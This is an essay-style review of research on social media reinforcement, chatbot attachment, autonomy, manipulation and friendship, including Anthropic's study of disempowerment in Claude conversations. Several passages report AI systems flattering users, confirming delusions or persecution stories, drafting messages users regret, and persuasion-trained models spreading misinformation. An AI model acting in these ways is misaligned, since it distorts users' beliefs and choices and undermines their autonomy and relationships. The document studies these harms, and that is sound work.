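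Shaping is the weakest part of the comparison. Skinner's team had a target behaviour in mind and led one bird towards it in steps. A company running an A/B test shows two designs to two groups of users and keeps the winner, so over many tests the product, rather than the user, changes by successive approximation, with users' clicks as the reward. A recommender that learns about each person separately could come closer to what Skinner did. Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a simulated recommender that led each user through stages, but nobody has shown that a real feed does this.

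### Likes and the timing of posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) pointed out that people often compared social media to a Skinner box on very little evidence. They tested the comparison on posting, treating posts as lever presses and likes as food rewards.

Their model is about how long a person waits between posts. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. A simple formula with this shape, where τ is the wait, C is how much the person minds the effort and R is the average rate of likes, is

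cost of waiting = C/τ + R × τ

The cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R). If C is 8 and R is 2, the best wait is two days. If R rises to 8, the best wait is one day, so quadrupling the likes halves the wait. In the model, people compare the likes on each post with what they have come to expect and adjust their pace slightly, so they don't need to calculate the best wait.

For about 70% of 2,039 Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a fixed personal rhythm did. Users waited about 18% less time between posts, or eight hours less, when their recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On three discussion forums, the difference was 8% for men's fashion, 16% for women's fashion and 18% for gardening.

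Likes and posting could rise together for some other reason, such as a holiday that gives people more to post about and better photos. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers controlled the likes, which supposedly came from other participants, and gave 0–9 per post in one half of the session and 10–19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. So likes affected how often people posted, though the effect was modest and the session was short.

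*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026), based on 2,696 Twitter users, confirms part of this account and corrects it. The researchers compared seven explanations of when people post. They explored one part of the data, registered their analysis publicly, then repeated it on 1,558 other users. In both parts, the explanation that fitted best combined learning from likes with habit, which they define as repeating one's recent pace whatever the reward, and it also fitted better than the 2021 model.

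Suppose a woman usually posts every two days but, if likes alone set her pace, would post daily after a run of popular posts. If habit gets a weight of 70% in a simple average, she will post every 1.7 days. At 100%, likes would not affect her pace. Turner and colleagues found that habit had more weight among people who posted often, older people and men, though the differences were small. So the heaviest posters, who look most like a rat pressing a lever for rewards, depended more on routine. The researchers suggest that changing the rewards may affect such people's posting less than changing the app's layout.

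Depression may also affect how people respond to likes. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users to test whether a day with more likes per post led to more posts the next day. They measured depression differently in each of three samples, using a diagnosis the user had mentioned on Twitter, a single survey question, or a standard questionnaire.

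| Group | Average effect of likes on next day's posts | Extra effect with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis mentioned on Twitter, or random users | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| One survey question | 0.006 (not reliably above zero) | 0.026 |
| Standard questionnaire | −0.017 | 0.008 |

The effects were very small. In the first group, a day with likes one standard deviation above the user's norm went with a rise in posting of about 0.03 standard deviations. In the third, more likes went with slightly less posting on average, which Mirea and colleagues think may be because likes reinforced posting less in people who received few of them. The link with depression had the same direction in all three groups, but it disappeared in the second when the researchers used the full five-point scale instead of splitting people into high and low. The link was not consistent for retweets.

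The study also can't show whether depression makes approval matter more or depending on approval makes people depressed. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between their measures of reward learning and happiness, but their happiness scale mostly captures positive feelings, so the two results needn't conflict.

These studies show that approval influences posting, but posting is a small part of what most people do on an app. They didn't test whether good clips reinforce scrolling. They also varied or tracked the rate of likes, whereas the slot-machine comparison depends on their unpredictability. Lindström and colleagues note that their main prediction holds on both ratio and interval schedules, so confirming it doesn't show which schedule an app resembles. Turner and colleagues assume a ratio schedule and say that real life is probably more complicated. To test the comparison, a researcher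 would have to give two groups the same number of likes or good clips, one in a regular pattern and one at random, and see which group kept posting or scrolling longer after the rewards stopped.

### Habit, self-control and the word "addiction"

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that examined whether people can manage their own use. The researchers paid some people to cut down on social media for a while, and let some set limits on their own future screen time.

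Payments lowered social media use, and it stayed lower after the payments ended. If each evening's choice were independent of the last, people would have returned to their earlier use immediately. The result suggests that using social media today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and that a break weakens that desire. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues does not include this effect.

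People who could set limits used social media substantially less. This suggests that they expected to overuse it and wanted help, because someone who uses an app exactly as much as they want to has no reason to restrict themselves in advance. Further evidence suggested that the participants took little account of how habits form and only partly recognised their lack of self-control. Unlike rats, people foresee the problem, but they underestimate it.

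Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on social media, the model would count 37 minutes as time they would rather have spent otherwise and the other 83 as wanted. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, rounds the share to about a third, but it restates the 2020 experiment and isn't a replication. The estimate also depends on how the model defines the amount of use a person with perfect self-control would choose.

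"Addiction" here is a technical term for a self-reinforcing habit combined with poor self-control. In ordinary speech it suggests an illness in which people continue a behaviour despite serious harm. An experiment that shows the technical kind doesn't show the medical kind, and an average over 2,000 people can't show how many have either. Lindström and colleagues say their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive or harmful. Users' descriptions of themselves are also a poor guide. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans said they were addicted to their phones, a proportion so high that the word would mean little more than "I use it too much".

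"Habit" is often a better word than "addiction". Anderson and Wood (2021) describe how cues in a person's surroundings come to trigger social media use automatically, even when the person wants to cut down. A man who reaches for his phone whenever he sits on the sofa may need to charge it in the kitchen. Telling him that he is ill could make him expect to fail. But a small number of people do suffer serious harm, and calling their problem a habit can hide how severe it is.

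The review *Old Strategies, New Environments* offers a way to think about these habits without treating them as a disease. It examines where ways of learning that serve people well offline go wrong online. Following approval is usually sensible when it comes from a few people who know you and took some trouble to give it, but a like takes almost no effort and can come from anyone.

### Liking and wanting

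The habit studies measure what people do, and the screen-time experiment shows that some of it is unwanted, but neither measures whether people enjoy it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed that enjoyment and motivation can occur separately. Rats that had lost nearly all the brain chemical dopamine would not seek out food, even when close to starving. But when sugar was placed on their tongues, they licked their lips just as other rats do, so they apparently still liked it. Berridge and Robinson concluded that liking and wanting depend partly on different brain systems.

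One theory of drug addiction is based on the difference between wanting a drug and enjoying it. Repeated use makes the wanting system more sensitive to the drug and to the sights and places associated with it, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. The addict then craves something that no longer brings much pleasure. A count of lever presses, or of visits to an app, would not show whether the user enjoyed the activity or only craved it.

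In two trials published in December 2025, Kirk and colleagues looked for such a separation in 3,534 British adults talking to chatbots. In the month-long trial, 2,028 people signed up for weekday conversations of five to ten minutes. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship by using a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. Adding theirs made Llama-3.1-70B joke, claim feelings and experiences, and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned participants to five strengths from −1 to +1, with 0 as the ordinary model. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot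 that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

People found the warm versions of the chatbot more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points to 4. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, which suggests that people were tiring of the warmth and getting used to the cold versions. They did not rate the warm versions as more helpful at any stage.

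Attachment showed the opposite trend, with participants growing sadder when each week's conversations ended. Over the month, this sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. Participants also felt better understood by the warm versions, by 10 points, but that feeling declined over the weeks, fastest with the warmest. In a good friendship, one would hope that feeling understood increases over time.

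At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could leave or stay to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Forty-four percent said goodbye. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the two trials. The warm versions didn't produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because people also often said goodbye to the coldest. After a month, but not after a single session, those who had talked to warm versions put their chance of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher.

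#### The dose curve

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. This differs from drug addiction, in which a larger dose usually leads to more dependence.

This is only partly comforting, because companies don't sell the most strongly relationship-seeking chatbots. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking every year. The typical 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28. A company that tuned its chatbot on users' ratings might well stop near 0.5, the strength people like most.

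#### Who came to want it more and like it less

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting had gone up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% whose wanting rose as their liking fell fit the pattern that Berridge and Robinson describe. The study's researchers estimate that one more person will develop this pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. They estimate one more for every 11 who talk to a warm chatbot about personal matters instead of a cold one about politics.

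The test behind these clinical-sounding numbers was lenient. It counted any fall in liking and any rise in wanting, however slight. The trial measured "wanting" by how sad participants felt when conversations ended, and this rating rose mainly when they were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad that something is over without craving it. The trial also paid people to turn up every weekday, so we can't tell from their attendance whether they wanted to. A better measure would be how often they opened the chatbot after the payments stopped.

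The same caution applies to what people said they would do in future. Someone who moves from 30 to 36 on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this" has become a little more open to AI companionship but may never try it, since stated intentions often fail to predict behaviour. Still, the shift shows that a month of use can change a stated preference, and random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot's manner caused the change. The simulations of changing tastes did not provide evidence of this kind.

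#### Mood and mental health

Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. The warm and cold groups ended up the same on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. For emotional health, the difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. People who had talked about their personal problems finished slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06) than people who had argued about politics. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the politics group had improved while the personal group had stayed the same, so the gap may reflect a benefit the personal group missed more than harm from talking about their problems.

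The narrow margin of error makes a large average effect within a month unlikely, good or bad. The study doesn't show what happens over years, and because it compares one chatbot with another, it doesn't show how participants would have fared over a month with neither. An average of zero could also hide large changes, for better or worse, in a few people. Kirk and colleagues studied the general population under close supervision, and they mention reports of severe crises among vulnerable users elsewhere.

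Conditioning explains only some of this. A chatbot answers every message, and a warm one is warm almost every time, so its rewards are closer to food on every lever press than to a slot machine's occasional payouts. On Skinner's account, a habit formed this way should fade quickly once the rewards stop, but the trial didn't follow people long enough afterwards to find out. A schedule of rewards also doesn't explain why someone would feel sad about losing a chatbot they had begun to find dull. They may have become attached to it, much as people miss a colleague they never especially enjoyed.

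## Autonomy and when influence undermines it

A man who opens a video app every night out of habit, or who misses a chatbot that had begun to bore him, may still be autonomous, depending on what autonomy requires. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes autonomy as self-rule, the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It has two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that one's values and motives are one's own, not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both require competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-control.

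Defining what makes a desire one's own is difficult because nobody invents their desires from nothing. Philosophers have to explain why a love of music picked up from a parent belongs to a person when a craving implanted by a hypnotist does not.

### Four accounts of autonomy

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him. The other is glad of it and would try to renew it if it faded, so only he takes the drug out of a desire he has made his own. Other philosophers turned Frankfurt's idea about free will into an account of autonomy, in which a desire is a person's own if they endorse being moved by it. By this standard, a man who watches strangers shouting and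 wishes he didn't want to is less autonomous than one who has decided that this is how he likes to relax.

But a hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the craving. Gerald Dworkin dealt with this in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) by adding a condition he called procedural independence. People must reach their endorsement without hypnosis, manipulation or anything else that subverts their ability to reflect. The condition doesn't restrict what people desire, so a nun and a gambler can both meet it. Dworkin gave examples of subversive influences but no general rule for identifying them.

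John Christman looked further back, at how the desire arose. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a desire is autonomous if the person wouldn't have resisted its development had they been paying attention to it, and if they can think about it clearly and without self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he changed the test to whether the person would feel alienated from the desire when reflecting on its history. Suppose someone shows the man a record of which clips the app tried on him, where he paused and what it showed him next. By this later test, his taste for shouting is his own if he can accept that history, but not if he feels used.

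Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), also consider a person's relationships and social position. On the milder versions, people need others to learn to reflect and to trust their own judgement. Marina Oshana defends a stronger version, on which a woman whose husband decides everything isn't autonomous, however gladly she accepts the arrangement. Her contentment may be an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the options she has. Critics reply that this view overrules people who have thought about their lives and like them.

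### Choice, competence, authenticity and felt control

Freedom of choice is different from autonomy. Users of a feed can choose among more videos than anyone could watch in a lifetime and still choose according to a taste that somebody else instilled in them. A patient with only one available treatment may accept it entirely for her own reasons. Frischmann and Selinger's *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* uses an older distinction between negative liberty, the absence of obstacles, and positive liberty, taking control of one's life. Autonomy is closer to positive liberty.

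Competence makes autonomy possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a swindler can deceive even a brilliant surgeon. Authenticity isn't enough either, because a prisoner may know exactly what he values and be unable to act on it.

The sense of being in control is the easiest of these to confuse with autonomy, partly because researchers can measure it with a questionnaire. Successful manipulation leaves that sense intact, since its victims believe they decided for themselves. People can also act autonomously without feeling in control. For example, a daughter who nurses her dying father because of her deepest values may say she has no choice. A survey in which people reported feeling in charge of their feeds would therefore not show whether they were.

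### Manipulation and its neighbours

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence on someone's decision-making, typically by exploiting a weakness. This separates it from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term, changes how options are presented while leaving all of them open and easy to take.

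Karen Yeung coined a term for the digital version in *"Hypernudge"* (2017). A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level nudges everyone in the same way. A hypernudge uses data about each person and keeps adjusting as that person responds. Yeung argued that asking people to consent to the use of their data doesn't make such influence legitimate. Here are some invented ways to keep the man on his app after eleven at night:

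| Influence | Example |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | A message correctly tells him that a guitar teacher he follows goes live at 11.15 |
| Coercion | The app threatens to delete his only copies of family photos if he leaves |
| Nudge | Autoplay is on unless he turns it off |
| Hypernudge | The app learns which clips stop him from leaving and changes its timing every night |
| Manipulation | The app holds back a friend's reply until he is about to leave, so that it seems to have just arrived |

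These kinds of influence can overlap. A hypernudge is also manipulation if it depends on the person not noticing it. But a hypernudge that the person has asked for, such as a reminder that adapts to their bedtime, isn't necessarily manipulation.

Manipulation may not require secrecy. A parent who says "don't worry about me, I'll spend Christmas alone" is manipulating the family, and everyone knows it. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence, in which the influencer wants the method to work but doesn't care whether it shows the other person any reasons. This definition fits optimised systems better than one based on secrecy, because a ranking algorithm has no secret plan and its designers may have no aim beyond raising a metric. It also covers more kinds of influence, including much ordinary salesmanship.

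### An argument about optimised systems

These ideas support an argument against systems tuned to engagement or approval:

1. A desire is a person's own only if they could accept how they came to have it.
2. Optimised systems form desires by whatever raises a metric, whether or not it gives people a reason.
3. Users can't readily see this happening or undo it.
4. So choices that come from these desires are less their own.

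The argument also assumes that people who saw the process would reject it, but some wouldn't. A man who learned how his feed had detected his taste for shouting might be amused and keep watching, and by Christman's test the taste would then count as his own. The conclusion therefore applies only to people who would object, and how many would is an empirical question.

#### Upbringing and universal control

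The argument requires only that people could accept, as adults looking back, the process that formed their desires. No child agrees to the process that gives her a language, a religion or a fear of dogs, so if consent were required, hardly anyone would have desires of their own. Many people are happy that their parents took them to church every week. Someone who realises that her parents frightened her into believing may not be happy about it, and it seems right to say that her belief is less her own.

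It's also unclear why a desire's origins should matter if the person has good reasons for it now. Suppose a man takes up the guitar to annoy his brother, but thirty years later he plays because he loves it. Few people would call his playing inauthentic. A defender of the argument can reply that a desire's history includes whatever has kept it going, and that the man can accept a history that includes thirty years of pleasure in playing.

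A harder problem is that the standards people use to judge how their preferences formed are also products of past influences. A system that changed a man's tastes might also change his view of which influences are acceptable. Christman's later version reduces the problem by requiring that people would accept the history of their preferences under a variety of conditions. For example, the man might consider his viewing after a month away from the app, or while he is with his sister. This wouldn't help if the system had affected all of those conditions, but few systems influence so much of a person's life.

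Skinner's claim that consequences control everyone's behaviour extends the objection to every desire a person has. It would defeat the argument only if autonomy required desires without causes. None of the four accounts requires that, because they distinguish between kinds of causes. For example, a listener who finds a mistake in an argument is no longer persuaded by it, whereas an unpredictable reward can keep influencing someone who has decided that it isn't worth having. The reward's effect therefore depends less on what the person thinks. Frischmann and Selinger accept that people are largely products of social conditioning, but they still defend a "freedom from engineered determinism", meaning that the built world should leave people room to shape themselves instead of making them fully predictable. Predictability is an imperfect sign of control, though, because an old friend may know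 exactly what you'll order in a restaurant without controlling your choice.

#### Advertising

Advertisers have long sold soap with pictures of happy families, which give nobody a reason to buy soap. If a feed undermines autonomy because it influences people without giving them reasons, then these ads do too, but most people don't think such ads have taken away their autonomy.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that if producers create the wants they satisfy, satisfying those wants can't be very urgent. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, including a love of literature, and that this doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek was right that a want can come from outside and still be worth having. But a child who learns to love novels comes to know what is good about them, while a shopper who sees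 a happy family in a soap advertisement learns nothing about the soap. The objection to optimised systems concerns influences like the advertisement.

Such systems may rely on reasons most of the time, as when people return to an app because it is useful. But the metric doesn't distinguish an increase gained by giving people reasons from one gained in another way. Research on persuasion illustrates the problem. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, published in July, cites experiments in which additional training made language models up to 51% more persuasive. Raters judged 15–40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion to be likely misinformation, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones. Rewarding a model only for changing minds would therefore not push it towards the truth.

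However, those models were optimised to persuade, while feeds are optimised for attention. The second premise also assumes that optimised systems form desires. The simulations of recommenders show how that could happen, but there is little evidence that real feeds give people lasting new tastes. If a feed mostly serves desires people already had, the argument applies to far fewer of their desires.

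#### Seeing the influence and undoing it

A critic can fairly ask what is hidden about social media's influence, since almost everyone knows that the companies want their attention. Many apps also offer a chronological feed or a time limit, and people delete accounts every day.

People can know that a system influences them without knowing how it has changed them. A user of X can look up how much weight the ranking gives a like or a reply, but he can't learn from the published weights which of his interests grew because the ranking kept showing him related posts. Even if he knew, the knowledge might not protect him, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you've measured them.

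The 2020 experiment on screen time suggested that a break weakens the habit, so people can undo some of the influence. The claim that users can't readily undo it is stronger for beliefs than for habits, because a person can put down a phone without knowing how the habit formed, but a false belief is hard to correct while it still seems true.

### Three difficult cases

The four accounts agree less than one might expect about three cases. In the first, a novelist sets her assistant to flatter her because harsh comments make her stop writing. In the second, a man has his chatbot write a message to his sister and sends it unchanged. In the third, a woman lets an assistant decide what she eats, whom she sees and which job she takes, and is happier than when she decided for herself.

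| Account | Chosen flattery | Scripted message | Contented delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous if he stands behind it | Autonomous |
| Dworkin | Autonomous, unless the flattery produced her approval of it | Autonomous if he judged the draft freely | Autonomous if she freely chose to delegate |
| Christman | Autonomous at first, uncertain later | Depends on how he came to want to send it | Depends on how the arrangement grew |
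| Relational (Oshana) | Depends on how much control the assistant has over her life | Autonomous if this is one message among many decisions | Not autonomous |

#### The novelist

The novelist has chosen openly and for a good reason. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots, distinguishes customisation, which the user specifies, from adaptation, which the machine initiates. It describes customisation as more intentional and potentially more transparent. The novelist customised her assistant, whereas people who received the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 hadn't asked for it.

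If a year of praise leaves her unable to bear an editor's notes, she will endorse the flattery more strongly than before, and on Frankfurt's account she will be at least as autonomous as she was. By Christman's test, she would have to consider how she lost her tolerance for criticism, and she might wish she had prevented that loss. None of the accounts of desire captures a further problem well. She knows that the assistant flatters her in general but can't tell which compliments she has earned, so she may send out a weak manuscript while acting entirely on her own values.

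#### The message to the sister

The man wants to make peace with his sister. The draft is fluent and calm, but it lists three times she let him down. He sends it because it sounds better than anything he could write. His desire for peace is authentic, but the message does not express it.

Using somebody else's words doesn't by itself make an action less one's own, as when people send greetings cards or let solicitors write their letters. It matters whether the man compared the words with what he meant, which is easy with a birthday card and harder with a page about his childhood. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 studies of human-computer interaction, lists identity and authorship as an area of risk distinct from agency and autonomy, but the two can affect each other here. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards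 the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. So the man may come to believe in the three grievances because he has read them in a message under his own name.

#### The woman who delegates

Dworkin's account allows that people who choose obedience, such as monks and soldiers, can be autonomous. If the woman concluded after careful thought that she makes bad decisions and would rather not make her own, he could call her autonomous too. Oshana couldn't, because somebody or something else now directs her life. By the same reasoning, the monk doesn't seem to be autonomous either, which many people find hard to accept.

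Andrea Westlund's relational account falls between them. It holds that autonomous people are ready to answer for their commitments when others question them. If a friend asks the woman why she turned down a job in Leeds, she meets that standard if she explains what she wants from her work and why she trusts the assistant to find it, but not if she can say only that the assistant told her to.

It also matters whether she could take the decisions back. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, describe an "autonomy situation", in which the user's decisions shift to the system or the system shapes them without the user's knowledge. They think the harm builds up over a relationship, so nobody could find it in a single answer. The woman may have begun by asking about recipes. If she never decided to hand over her career, and has since lost the confidence to choose for herself,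 her happiness is weak evidence that she is autonomous. If she could resume control next week and doesn't want to, there is a strong case that she is.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for problems of this kind in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Their term is "situational disempowerment", which comes in degrees and can take three forms:

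1. The person has a false picture of the facts.
2. The person makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own.
3. The person acts in ways that don't fit what they value.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really think so. Or she could ask it to write her public comment and end up submitting one that misstates her position.

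The definition covers the novelist who overrates her book because it includes true beliefs. It doesn't treat deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered under this definition. The woman who delegates wouldn't count as disempowered either if her assistant's decisions matched her values, and this is where the definition differs most from Oshana's.

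#### Potential and actual disempowerment

A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and the patient's understanding of the illness. That control could harm the patient, but a good doctor uses it in the patient's interest. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as people acting on a false belief or saying they regretted following advice.

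| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

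The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so dividing it by the previous column wouldn't give the proportion of severe cases that ended badly. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

Severe potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations for each kind. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a cautious figure for a large chatbot, a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 such conversations a day. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show how these are spread across users. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one such exchange in that year. If a few troubled users accounted for most of them, nearly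 everyone else would have none.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5% of those about health or society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up around 40% of use, was below 1%. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Signs of disempowerment were more common when users were vulnerable, were attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority.

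Chatbots seldom invented the falsehoods, and more often endorsed what users already believed, including stories of persecution, or claimed to know what an absent person was thinking. Users usually asked for this, wanting to know whether a partner was manipulating them or what to text back, and they rarely objected to the answer. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that the chatbot wrote or helped them write, mostly to partners and relatives. Many regretted it at once, and some said "it wasn't me". By contrast, most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, which partly supports the claim that people can't easily see such influence.

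#### Approval, reward and the rise over time

Claude's users can rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. They gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many already regretted it.

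The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a person might have given a thumbs-up because the chatbot took an interest in her marriage, not because it told her to leave it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. But the ratings do show that, on average, users didn't rate disempowering conversations lower than others.

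Sharma and colleagues then tested whether using a reward model to select replies would make disempowering ones more common. They created 360 conversations designed to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This reward model therefore neither encouraged disempowering replies, as raw thumbs-up ratings might, nor discouraged them.

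The software that judged those replies was unreliable, and it sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added "but you know best". Its standard is also debatable, because it counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, although a friend who says "yes, that was unkind" may be helping you.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase took several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot. The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed, since users of a better model have fewer plain failures to complain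 about. Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed.

#### A company studying its own product

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Claude models sorted the conversations, which outsiders can't inspect. The company has an interest in low numbers, but the paper also reports results that don't flatter it. The researchers also published their instructions to the classifiers so that others could examine different chatbots.

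The main classifier came within one step of human judgements more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would miss only the severe cases. Small errors can also distort the figures for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of reality, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. However, an earlier screening step discarded just over 10% of the conversations that deserved a closer look. The figures are best read as rough estimates, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

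### Other evidence on AI and autonomy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects evidence on other threats to autonomy, much of it about competence. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided in the three months after they began using AI support, though other changes during those months may have contributed. In a survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools had lower scores for critical thinking, but the participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

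Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence, give firmer results. In a randomised trial, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. This matters for the man with the drafted message, because changing a fluent draft takes more effort than sending it.

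Figures from OpenAI suggest that some ChatGPT users are emotionally dependent on it. About 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, which would be roughly a million people among 700 million. These signs don't establish that the users have lost control of their lives or that ChatGPT caused the attachment.

Very little of this research follows people for long. According to the report, independent researchers have limited access to records of how people use chatbots, and it is hard to separate a temporary adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. The report describes the idea that individual losses could together weaken institutions as highly speculative. The United Nations panel similarly found in July 2026 that evidence on autonomy was still emerging and consisted of snapshots, such as engagement figures and case studies, that don't show how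 effects accumulate.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI. Two teams could follow the woman who delegates for ten years, record the same decisions and contentment, and still disagree about whether she had lost any autonomy.

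## Effects on close relationships

Close relationships, unlike autonomy, involve a second person. When the man asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong in the quarrel with his sister, she isn't there to give her side, and the answer may affect whether he rings her. Many people have conversations like his. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, cites surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, and nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of with people.

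### What friendship involves

Philosophers usually start from Aristotle's account of friendship in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in which friends wish each other well for the other's own sake and each knows that the other does. Aristotle contrasts this with a love of wine. People wish wine well only in the sense that they hope it keeps until they can drink it, and wine can't return the feeling. He also thought that friendships based only on usefulness or pleasure tend to end when the usefulness or pleasure does.

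Later Roman and Greek writers stressed honest correction. Cicero held that friends should give frank advice and accept it. Plutarch, in an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend, wrote that he had no need of a friend who changed and nodded whenever he did, because his shadow did that better. He also warned that skilled flatterers imitate frankness by scolding people for trivial faults while ignoring serious ones.

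Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argue in *Friendship and the Self* (1998) that close friends let each other direct and interpret them. A man might go to the ballet because his friend loves it, or realise that he always has to be right because she teases him about it. On this view, changing each other's preferences is part of friendship, so changing a user's tastes doesn't by itself make a chatbot a bad friend.

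Care for someone's own sake is easiest to recognise when it is unwelcome. A friend who thinks a man drinks too much may tell him so, even if they then spend the evening in silence. A chatbot trained on approval can be attentive and useful in most conversations, but when the user's good conflicts with the user's approval, the training favours approval. Some companies also charge for particular relationship roles. Scientific American reports that users of Replika, a companion app, can choose a type of relationship but must pay for some, such as partner or spouse.

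John Danaher argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that friendship with machines is possible. He says that we can't look inside our human friends, so we judge whether they care by how consistently they behave as if they do, and that we should judge machines the same way. Alexis Elder disagrees in *False Friends and False Coinage* (2015), comparing such machines to counterfeit money, which isn't real money even if the person who accepts it never finds out.

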